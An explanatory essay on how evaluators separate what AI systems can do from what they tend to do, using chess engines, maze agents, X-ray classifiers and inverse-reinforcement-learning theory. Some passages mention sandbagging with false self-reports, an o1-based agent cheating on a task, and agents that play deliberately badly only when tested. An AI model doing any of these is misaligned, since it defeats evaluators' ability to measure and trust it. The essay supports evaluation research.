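# Separating capability from propensity in AI systems without a conversational interface

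## What is the difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do?

In artificial intelligence (AI) testing, a capability is something a system can do and a propensity is something it tends to do. Evaluators try to measure the two separately because a system may be able to do something but rarely do it. Their usual methods suit chatbots, which take instructions and answer questions. Many other AI systems, such as programs that play games, control robots, label photographs or predict the shapes of proteins, are tested without any exchange of words, and it is less clear how, or whether, capability and propensity differ in them.

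A chess program on its beginner setting might throw away a won game by putting its queen where a pawn can take it. The program may have failed to find the better move, or it may have found it and played another. The opponent sees only the move that was played, so they can't tell which happened.

The explanation depends on how the makers produced the weak play. According to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020), the main method in 2020 was to limit how many moves ahead the program searches. Such a program misses a better move that it might have found with a longer search. If a program learns by playing against itself, the makers can also stop its training early, in which case it never acquires the skill.

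The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human player, chose another method. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program on a reduced skill level picks at least four candidate moves, then adds a random bonus to the scores of the slightly worse ones. The bonus is bigger at lower levels, so the program will probably pass over its best candidate. At the lowest level, though, it chooses after searching only one half-move deep (one move by one player), so even its best candidate may be a poor move. A blunder at that level can therefore result from both limited ability and ability held back.

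Maia is harder to explain. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained it on games between people to predict the move a human player of a given strength would make. Its successor Maia-2, which Jiao, Eilender and colleagues study in *Playing Dumb* (2026), is a single neural network that takes the board position and both players' skill ratings as input. Given a low rating, it predicts a beginner's blunder and so plays one. No programmer wrote a step that discards a better move, so nobody can tell from the code whether Maia-2 had found one.

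### Why evaluators want to know both

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, give the usual informal definitions of capability as what a system "can do" and propensity as what it "tends to do". The AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research has contrasted what a model "can" do with what it "wants" to do. The post *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* (2024) quotes that wording, but its preferred description leaves out motives and covers only which behaviours a model prioritises in practice.

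Slightly fuller definitions help with systems that have no obvious wants. A capability is what a system would achieve under suitable conditions, whether or not it normally does so. A propensity is what a system tends to do when several behaviours are within its reach. A game-playing system with only one legal move therefore reveals no propensity by playing it. Both terms describe what would happen in circumstances that may never arise, just as "fragile" can describe a glass that nobody has dropped. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal account on that comparison.

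Measuring capability and measuring propensity cannot replace each other. In Apollo's example, a very powerful model might be able to create a pandemic virus but never do so. A capability test alone would rate it the same as a model that creates one on request. According to CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, tests of dangerous capabilities give an upper bound on the risk, while propensity tests show which default behaviours might cause trouble. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (safety chapter listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of systemic risk and commits its signatories to testing for both.

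There is also a more practical reason to separate capability from propensity: each distorts the measurement of the other. A model gives truthful answers if it has the right information and reports it honestly, so its truthfulness score can rise because it has learned more facts, even if it has become no more honest. Propensity can also obscure capability. CeSIA cites a run in which an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cheated on a research-engineering task, which left open whether it could have done the task properly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports experiments on four propensities, including risk aversion, in which systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differed.

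### What conversation contributes to a test

An evaluator separates a chatbot's capabilities from its propensities mostly by talking to it. To learn whether the model can do something, the evaluator asks for it directly and gives every encouragement. To learn whether the model tends to do it, the evaluator sets up a situation in which the behaviour is one of several options and watches what happens. Conversation serves four purposes in such a test, which are easy to overlook because a single typed paragraph can serve most of them at once.

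A prompt tells a chatbot which task to perform. CeSIA describes capability tests as showing what a model can do "when directed", and a chatbot can be directed with one sentence, such as "find the best move for White". The chess network Maia-2 takes only a position and two rating categories as input, so an evaluator can't ask it for the best move. Even in the top category, which covers players rated 2000 and above, it predicts what a strong human would play, mistakes included. Image classifiers raise the same difficulty. A network whose only possible outputs are dog breeds will label a photograph of a cat as a breed of dog, and that answer doesn't show whether the network can distinguish cats from dogs.

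A conversational prompt can also give a model a reason to try. Voudouris and colleagues list features of a prompt that might change what a language model is inclined to do, including whether the prompt presents an act as justified, whether the user seems malicious or vulnerable, and whether there are signs of monitoring. A chess network receives no such cues. If an agent learned from rewards, they gave it something like an incentive during training. After training, it usually acts the same way whether or not it still receives rewards, so an evaluator who suspects that it is playing below its strength cannot get it to play better by offering a larger reward. It is also unclear what "trying harder" would mean for a network that performs the same fixed calculation on every input.

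Tests are also easier to vary for a chatbot than for a robot. Romero and colleagues had a language model write 8,376 multiple-choice items for their battery of 28 propensities, set in contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity. To place a chatbot on the scale for one propensity, an evaluator can give it the items repeatedly under different standing instructions, which push it from one extreme of the trait towards the other. The items are rough, however. Each is labelled with the range of the trait at which its intended answer is correct, and a second language model that could not see the labels gave exactly the same range for only 30.5% of the items, though it came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Even so, an evaluator of robots cannot expect to have thousands of such items, because each variation requires somebody to rearrange real objects or build another simulated scene.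 The system's inputs must also register the change. Telling a chatbot that it is being examined may alter its answers, but a chess engine receives the same position whether or not it is being examined.

Finally, a chatbot can report on itself. An evaluator can ask whether it noticed the threat to the queen or held anything back, and can often read the reasoning it wrote before answering. These reports may be wrong, and a system that underperforms on purpose (evaluators call this sandbagging) may give false ones, but an evaluator can check them against behaviour. The closest equivalent in a chess network is its full output. Maia-3, a later model in the Maia line, assigns a probability to each of 4,352 possible moves (Litman, 2026, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*). An evaluator can use these probabilities to see whether the better move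 came a close second, but not to learn why it came second.

### Kinds of system that do not converse

Many of these systems come from reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. An agent acts in a real or simulated environment and receives a reward, a number its designers have assigned to certain outcomes. Training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. In chess, the only reward might be one point for a win, so the return is the result of the game. In a driving simulator that adds reward for distance and subtracts it for collisions, the return is the sum of many rewards and penalties.

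Training produces a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to turn observations into actions. A policy often gives a probability for every available action, and a separate step then picks one. The term is also used outside RL. Litman uses it for the move probabilities of Maia-3, a network that learned by imitating people.

An evaluator has the fewest inputs to vary when testing an RL agent with one fixed task. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind trained through self-play to reach superhuman chess, takes in a position and returns a move. The goal of winning is not an input, because the reward built it into the network during training. The evaluator can change the position or the search time, and must infer the rest from the moves.

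Some agents take an additional input that specifies what to achieve. A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of the desired outcome, such as target coordinates for a robot arm or a picture of the finished arrangement. A return-conditioned policy receives the numerical return it should obtain. With either, the evaluator can again specify the task, but only in terms the policy learned in training, and a request for a low return is an odd instruction.

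A robot that accepts text commands is like a chatbot in that an evaluator can easily reword its instructions. It takes in camera images and a sentence such as "put the cup in the sink", but it responds only with movements, not a reply. It may be doing what it usually does with a cup, regardless of the command.

A predictive model has learned only to predict data: the label on a photograph, tomorrow's weather, the structure of a protein, the next move of a human player. Success for such a model means matching the data, and this makes "failure" a slippery word. When Maia-2 gives away its queen on a low rating, it has failed at chess. If a player of that rating would have given away the queen too, it has also succeeded at the one task its designers trained it for. (Maia-2 shares a feature with the agents that take a score as input, since the evaluator sets the rating. The kinds overlap.)

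### Training further and looking inside

Evaluators can't question a system that has no conversational interface, so they often turn to the network itself. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small amount of data. It adjusts all or only a few of the network's weights, the numbers that store the results of training. If the model shows a skill after a little fine-tuning, it may already have had that skill, or the fine-tuning may have taught it.

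A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from the network's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output, without changing the network. The researcher records this activity for many chess positions, labels each position by whether, for example, the queen is under attack, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activity alone. Accurate predictions on new positions show that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Litman recounts that earlier researchers probed AlphaZero this way and found that the "bishop pair", a player's possession of both bishops, showed up most clearly late in training and in the middle to late layers.

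Jiao and colleagues applied both tools to Maia-2, on positions where it blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. Their probes covered 172 chess concepts, including threats to particular pieces. Average accuracy was about 96% and barely changed with the rating, so at the beginner setting the network still held the information it failed to use when it blundered. They then fine-tuned only the network's last layer, which holds 8.2% of its parameters. In the lowest band of ratings, the share of positions in which the network chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

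That is good evidence that the network keeps much of what strong play needs at the beginner setting. It is weaker evidence about chess in general, because Maia-2 could already solve the positions at a higher rating setting, and because the researchers trained a separate last layer for each concept, using the correct moves. It also does not point to deliberate concealment, a caution Jiao and colleagues give about language models. In Maia-3, however, Litman found that the computation behind a move shifts towards deeper layers as the rating rises. For a fork, an attack on two pieces at once, the shift is roughly half to nine-tenths of a layer out of eight. A weak setting in that network therefore differs from a strong one in more than the last step.

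People could disagree about whether Maia-2 can play the better move on its beginner setting. One could say it can, because the same weights find the move once the rating is raised. Another could say it can't, because the unmodified network plays the blunder with this input, and a network with a new last layer is a different network. This disagreement would hardly arise with a chatbot, because the evaluator could tell it to play its best. CeSIA's phrase "when directed" assumes this is possible. Stockfish can't be directed in words either, yet its code shows that it ranks one move highest and plays another. But people wrote that step by hand, and a trained network contains no such line. This leaves open whether the distinction between capability and propensity is a fact about systems that conversation only makes easier to observe, or a by-product of being able to instruct them.

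## Can the distinction be defined without mentioning instructions?

Instructing a system is one way to find out what it can do, but a definition of capability need not mention instructions. Researchers have proposed several definitions that leave them out, and two simple systems can be used to test these definitions. The first is an agent that learned by RL to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. Its training is over, and it now takes a picture of the maze and outputs moves. The second is an image classifier that takes a chest X-ray and outputs "disease" or "no disease". Neither has an input through which an evaluator could give it instructions.

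The classifier's capability looks easy to define. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a test score means little without a theory of what it is to be capable, and they use a rare-disease detector as an example of a system with an obvious theory. It is capable to the extent that it finds the disease when it is present and avoids false alarms, among the patients it will actually serve. The evaluator still has to pick the right measure. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a classifier that always outputs "no disease" is right 99% of the time and detects nothing. It is less obvious what would count as a propensity of the classifier.

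### Demands and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues separate capability from propensity by asking what in the situation makes the behaviour more or less likely. A capability varies with the demands of the task (whatever makes it harder), while a propensity varies with the incentives (whatever makes the system more or less inclined to do it). They write both as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the context π and the system's properties θ. The two differ only in which part of the context the evaluator varies.

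To measure a capability or a propensity, an evaluator must first propose which features of the context affect the behaviour. The evaluator must then measure those features independently of the system's results, because otherwise "difficult" just means "whatever this system gets wrong". Finally, the evaluator varies the features and records how the probability of the behaviour changes. Voudouris and colleagues think that ordinary benchmark scoring skips these steps. They compare it to dipping eight assorted objects into a cup of tea, noting that five reacted, and reporting the tea's temperature as 62.5%.

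An evaluator can measure a capability without instructions by varying what the task demands. For example, the evaluator can count the junctions in a maze before the agent runs it, then plot the agent's success rate against the count. For the classifier, the evaluator can vary the blur of the X-ray or the size of the shadow that indicates disease. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) extends this idea by inferring several abilities at once from tasks with different demands, including tasks for simulated agents. One of these abilities is object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. If an agent reaches food that it can see but fails once the food rolls behind a wall, it probably lacks object permanence rather than the ability to steer.

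Incentives are harder to translate. An evaluator could put a small piece of cheese near the maze agent and a large one far away, then vary their sizes and see when the agent changes its route. But distance is both a demand and an incentive, because a longer route has more places to go wrong and many RL methods give less weight to later rewards. The evaluator can partly separate the two by removing the nearer piece. If the agent then reliably reaches the far one, it can cover the distance.

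The X-ray has no equivalent of the larger cheese, because the pixels don't show that a missed case may be far worse for a hospital than a false alarm. The staff allow for this by setting a threshold, the estimated probability of disease above which the system reports it. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% makes the system report disease more often, yet the network ranks ill patients above healthy ones exactly as well as before. Propensity appears to change while capability stays constant, but the propensity belongs to the network and the threshold together, and the hospital chose the threshold. For this sort of reason, Voudouris and colleagues ask evaluators to say exactly which system they are measuring. A glass in a protective box is still fragile, although the glass and box together may not be. Whether the network alone could have a propensity depends on whether a pure predictor responds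 to incentives, which is disputed.

### Whether a frozen policy has incentives

The maze agent had incentives during training, but it may not have them now. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's smallest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30.

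Suppose the cheese is now on the right only a tenth of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will start going left. A policy that has finished training and can't see the cheese will keep going right and succeed 30% of the time. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the RL training process counts as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in the changed world, but that the trained policy generally does not. They say the same of a thermostat, which won't adapt if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. People usually do adapt, and they are easy to test partly because somebody can tell them what has changed.

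If this is right, the dispositional definition of propensity must be adjusted somewhat to fit a frozen agent. The maze agent can see the cheese, so it can respond to a larger piece or a new location. It responds to a cue that came before reward in training, not to the reward itself. Adding the reward to its inputs might not help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that could observe its reward and kept following a misleading partner as its losses grew. An evaluator can still vary the visible cues and call the resulting pattern a propensity, but "incentive" then means something that used to predict reward, which is narrower than a reason to act.

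### Too little and too much

A second definition avoids incentives altogether and looks at the shape of a curve. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* starts from a formula that psychologists use to score educational tests:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is a positive number that sets how steeply the curve rises. The chance of success is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, and extra ability never lowers that chance.

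Propensities often don't behave like that, because a system can have too much of a trait as well as too little. The paper therefore gives each task a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and multiplies two curves together:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

The first curve is low when the system has too little of the trait, and the second is low when it has too much. The other two symbols, a′ and A, are corrections that make the probability exactly 1 midway between the limits and keep it close to 0.5 at the limits. If r is half the distance between the limits, then a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)².

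Caution in a maze would fit this pattern. Suppose the short route runs along a slippery ledge beside a pit, and the agent has limited time. A reckless agent falls in, and an overcautious one takes the long way round and runs out of time. The table gives the chance of success at five levels of caution, with a = 1.

| Caution (θ) | Limits −2 and 2 | Limits −2 and 20 | One-sided formula, b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
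| −4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Giving the agent more time raises the upper limit, b_u, and the two-sided curve approaches the one-sided one. As b_u goes to infinity, so does r. Then e^(1/r) approaches 1, which makes a′ approach a, while A and the second curve both approach 1. That leaves σ(a(θ − b_l)), the capability formula with b_l as the difficulty, so on this account a capability is a trait that a system cannot have too much of.

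The definition needs no instruction or reward, so it applies readily to a frozen policy, but it has trouble with single tasks. If the evaluator removes the pit and leaves the time limit, less caution is always better and the curve has only one side again (it now slopes downwards), yet caution hasn't become a capability or the lack of one. Every test item that Romero and colleagues generated for the later battery of 28 propensities likewise penalises an excess in one direction only. With the X-ray classifier, too, being readier to report disease can only help on an ill patient's X-ray and can only hurt on a healthy patient's. The best level lies in between only for a mixture of patients, so the evaluator has to look at the curve over a range of tasks.

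The evidence for the two-sided formula comes entirely from language models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* tested twelve of them, ten from six open families plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The four propensities were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. Seven graded prompts pushed each model from one extreme to the other, and for most combinations of model and trait, the measured propensity had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the prompted level. Adding propensities to capabilities also improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. The predictions were tested on six existing benchmarks, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain was 0.019 when the predictor had not seen the benchmark before. When it had seen other questions from the same benchmark, the gain was only 0.0015, which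 could easily be noise.

Those are small gains, and they may not carry over to other kinds of system. The paper leaves agents for future work, and its tests included no robot controllers or image classifiers. Its procedure also depends on language more than its formula does, because the items were written questions and another language model read them to set the limits. For the maze, an engineer could try to calculate the limits from the width of the ledge and the time allowed, but someone would have to check that those limits predict what real agents do.

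### How quick is "quickly tuned"?

Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in a given setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. The model need not represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. Tuning can mean rewording a prompt or fine-tuning on a small amount of data, so the definition covers both the maze agent and the classifier.

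The distinction applies naturally to a classifier that has learned a shortcut. Suppose nearly all the ill patients in the training data came from one hospital, whose scanner prints a mark in the corner of each X-ray, and the network learned to look for the mark. On X-rays without marks, it does no better than chance. If fifty more examples are enough to make it use the lungs instead, when a new network would need fifty thousand, then it was capable of detecting the disease all along. Its goal, in this thin sense, was to detect the mark. There is some evidence that abilities can persist unseen like this. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that fine-tuned models that no longer did their original task well could do it again once a "wrapper" added by fine-tuning was removed or trained away.

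One consequence is that goals become a subset of capabilities, whereas Voudouris and colleagues treat capabilities and propensities as conceptually independent. An agent that always heads for the cheese but keeps getting stuck on corners would not have cheese as a goal, because it doesn't perform the task well, even though most people would still say it tends to go for cheese.

The word "quickly" is a bigger problem. Suppose a new maze agent needs a million episodes to learn to reach a blue exit. If the trained agent needs only a thousand, or 0.1% as many, it surely learns quickly. If it needs 400,000, or 40%, the answer is unclear because the definition sets no cut-off. The comparison with learning from scratch can also make an existing capability look absent. Any new agent might learn to turn left at every junction in 50 episodes, and the trained one might take 40 to unlearn its old behaviour.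 The trained agent is hardly quicker, even though it could already turn left. The opposite error is likely with image classifiers. A network trained on everyday photographs may learn to read X-rays much faster than a new network, because edges and textures look similar in both kinds of image. It would then count as capable of detecting a disease it had never seen.

Shah and colleagues call their definition provisional and hope for a better one. It works best when tuning takes either almost no effort or about as much as starting again.

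### What a system would do if it tried

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional: a person can do something if trying would lead them to do it. Harding and Sharadin adapt this analysis in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, where a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience and don't claim that a model has a will.

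In their test for trying, the output should change when the evaluator alters something relevant to the task and stay the same when the evaluator alters something irrelevant. A chatbot told to answer 57 to everything will get 23 + 34 right, but it will still answer 57 when the question becomes 24 + 34. It wasn't adding, so its correct answer isn't evidence that it can add. The evaluator discards such outputs and counts the successes among the rest.

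Harding and Sharadin developed the test for language models, but it doesn't require an instruction. If the maze agent is trying to reach the cheese, its route should change when the evaluator moves the cheese and stay the same when the evaluator repaints the walls. The classifier with the shortcut fails the test, because erasing the hospital's mark changes its answer and erasing the shadow on the lung doesn't. The test may also offer a way to define propensity without incentives. Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting how often a model tries, and for the maze agent that could be the share of mazes in which its route depends on the cheese.

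Inability can look like not trying. Suppose a classifier without the shortcut detects large shadows but not small ones. Among 100 ill patients, it identifies the 60 with large shadows and misses the other 40. When the evaluator erases a small shadow, the answer stays "no disease", so by this test the network wasn't trying, and the evaluator discards the case. The 60 remaining answers are all correct, so a classifier that misses 40% of ill patients gets a perfect score. Harding and Sharadin warn against trusting the result when a model tries on only a narrow range of cases, and they allow for other tests, including ones that look inside the network. The evaluator could also enlarge the small shadow until the answer changes, and then count the original miss as a failed attempt. But the verdict would then depend on how large a change the evaluator allowed.

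A system that never tries is a harder case. Harding and Sharadin imagine a language model trained so successfully against hate speech that no prompt could produce any. The model may still be such that it would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can produce hate speech. They doubt that there is a definite answer to whether it would succeed if it tried. One repair they mention is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. For a language model, availability could depend on the probability it gives to the relevant text. A maze agent's policy often gives probabilities to moves, so the repair might suit it too. They leave open how best to test for trying in systems trained by RL.

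### Where language is still needed

None of the four definitions requires language, though some of the methods for applying them do. The gap between definition and practice is largest for the two-sided formula, whose tests so far have used written items, written prompts and a language model as annotator. Without language, the dispositional account needs a theory of what makes the task hard or tempting, the tuning account needs access to the network's weights, and the conditional account needs a list of relevant and irrelevant changes. On the whole, capability is easier to define than propensity for a system that takes no instructions. The maze agent has propensities if learned cues can count as incentives, while the classifier has them only if a fixed threshold, or a tendency to rely on one feature of the image, is enough.

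The definitions can still disagree about whether the same network has a capability. One example is whether the classifier that looks for the hospital's mark can detect the disease. On the dispositional account it can't, at least as it stands, because varying the size of the shadow on unmarked X-rays wouldn't affect its success. On the tuning account it can, provided that a few dozen examples are enough to correct it. On the conditional account it never tries, so the evaluator has no attempts to count. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned network as a different model, as one could with Maia-2 and its new last layer, but they accept that if little fine-tuning is needed, that is indirect evidence about the original.

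## Can behaviour alone tell inability from unwillingness?

An agent that turns left at every junction may be unable to turn right, or it may be able to and never do it. A tester who has settled on a definition of capability still has to decide which is true, often from the agent's behaviour alone. A mathematical proof shows that this is impossible without some further assumption about the agent.

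The proof comes from work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which tries to infer a reward from behaviour instead of learning behaviour from a reward. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. Most IRL methods assume that the observed agent acts optimally or makes only random mistakes. People also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the observed person is. Their question was about human preferences, but their proof applies to any policy, including a trained network's.

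### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into two hidden parts. A reward function R represents what the agent wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. A planner p, which includes the agent's skills, mistakes and biases, turns the reward function into behaviour, described by a policy π, so p(R) = π. Roughly, an inability belongs to the planner and an unwillingness to the reward function.

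Suppose the agent faces one junction and wants either left or right. Four planner-reward pairs make it turn left:

| What the agent wants | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Left | Picks the most rewarding action |
| Right | Picks the least rewarding action |
| Left | Turns left whatever the reward |
| Right | Turns left whatever the reward |

The top row describes a competent agent doing what it wants, and the bottom row describes an agent that wants to go right but can't. The second row fits the behaviour equally well, though it looks perverse.

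The general proof is that, for any policy, one can define a planner that outputs that policy whatever reward function it receives. This planner fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with any reward function, so the observer can't exclude any of them.

### Why more mazes and simpler explanations don't settle it

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, meaning what the agent would do in every situation, so watching it in more mazes would not change the result.

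Observing more of the agent's behaviour rules out many planners without favouring any reward function over another. With two junctions, the agent may want to go left or right at each, which gives four possible reward functions. There are also four possible policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. After the tester sees the agent turn left at the first junction, 128 planners remain compatible with each reward function. After a left turn at the second, 64 remain for each.

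More data is much more useful if the tester knows that the agent is rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact ambiguity that remains for agents that choose better actions with higher probability. In a fixed environment, two reward functions r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy if and only if

r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Φ can be any bounded function that assigns a number to each situation. The extra terms cancel along every route, apart from an amount fixed by the starting point, so they can't change what the agent does. Observing behaviour in other environments can help identify the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the environments' dynamics differ enough, the inferred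 reward will carry over to new environments, even if some ambiguity remains.

When rationality is unknown, one might instead choose the simplest explanation, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But adding a few lines to a program for the policy is enough to generate several implausible pairs. In one, the reward is the same whatever the agent does, and the planner just follows the policy. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. These pairs are therefore always among the simplest, even if complexity includes the program's running time as well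 as its length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than the silly ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This step looks weaker, because a sensible explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If a chess program searches for winning lines, "search for a win" may be a far shorter description of its play than any list of its moves.

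This objection does not solve the problem of reversed signs. A programmer can add two minus signs to a description of an agent that tries to win and get a description of one that wants to lose but always picks the option it likes least. The two descriptions are almost the same length and predict exactly the same moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that no observation of the agent can supply. People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions. A tester would be making one by assuming that an agent that reached the cheese in nine mazes was also trying to reach it in the tenth.

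### What the theorem leaves open to testers

Despite the theorem, a tester who knows the policy can predict what the agent will do without choosing between the compatible pairs of planner and reward, because they all yield that policy. Success also still shows capability, since an agent that reliably turns right at blue doors is able to do so whatever its reward. Failures are harder to interpret because they could come from the planner or from the reward.

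The theorem still applies when testers can change the environment, because it assumes they already know the agent's full policy, and each new maze only reveals part of that policy. Real testers never know the full policy, so new mazes are worth running. If the agent turns right in some of them, its steering isn't jammed. If it turns left in all of them, all four pairs in the table remain possible.

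Retraining a network or looking inside it can provide information that the policy doesn't contain. For example, two networks might both turn left in every situation, but one might learn to turn right in ten episodes of retraining and the other in ten thousand. The theorem doesn't cover that difference. However, the tester still has to assume that quick learning indicates an existing ability.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show how looking inside an agent could help. Alice holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Either motive leads to the same call, but through a different algorithm. One estimates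 her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is low. Someone who could read the algorithm might therefore learn what she wants, if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. A trained network has no such labels, so a researcher has to establish what its internal activity represents.

### Supplying the missing assumption

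Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two ways around the theorem in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. One is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known, then use it to infer rewards elsewhere. The other is to assume that the planner is close to optimal and adjust it to fit the behaviour. Both also assume that the agent plans the same way across similar tasks.

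The researchers simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents were optimal and others had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about where a move would lead. Each type also had a version with random noise. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning, then searched for the reward function that best explained the behaviour. They scored the result by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

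| Assumption about the agent | Share of maximum reward, averaged over all agents |
|---|---|
| Rewards known for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Planner starts near optimal, then adjusts | 86.4% |
| Noisily rational, with no adjustment | 79.7% |
| Optimal, with no adjustment | 67.0% |
| Planner and reward learned together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. Although the same version learned almost nothing about an optimal agent's goals, it correctly predicted the agent's moves in new grids 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal.

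For the optimal agent, the planning network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9% of the reward, compared with 98.1% for an exact mathematical planner. These were simple simulated tasks, and a better network might narrow the gap.

Both assumptions may fail in the cases that matter most to evaluators. Developers know the reward they used to train an AI system, but the trained policy may be pursuing something else. An agent that plays well in training and deliberately badly in tests also breaks the assumption that it plans in the same way throughout. An evaluator who assumed that Maia-2 was near-rational on its beginner setting would wrongly conclude that losing its queen was its goal.

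Even if an AI is fully rational, its behaviour may not reveal why it makes a particular choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses the better of two treatments and knows their effects exactly. A tester wants to know what it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The observed data fit two different internal models of the disease, one favouring each treatment for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's preference for the second treatment over the first could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. A surprising choice could therefore reflect a different belief about the world rather than a lack of skill or a different goal.

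### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Some researchers ask how useful it is to describe an agent as wanting something, rather than what it really wants. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of this called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). An agent scores highly for a goal if assuming that it pursues the goal predicts its actions much better than chance.

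The tester begins by writing the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. For every average score that an agent could achieve, the tester finds the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This gives a family of policies ranging from the worst possible through purely random to the best possible. The tester then picks the member of the family that best predicts the agent's behaviour and compares it with a uniform guess:

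MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π[Σ(log π′(d | s) − log(1/n))]

Here π is the agent's policy, π′ is a member of the family, d is the action taken in situation s, and n is the number of available actions. The sum runs over all the agent's decisions.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sits in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. With only one decision, every policy in the family gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β is the rationality parameter. The probability of moving towards the cheese is therefore e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions is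 then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for a uniform guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

The same calculation gives the scores of other mice:

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |

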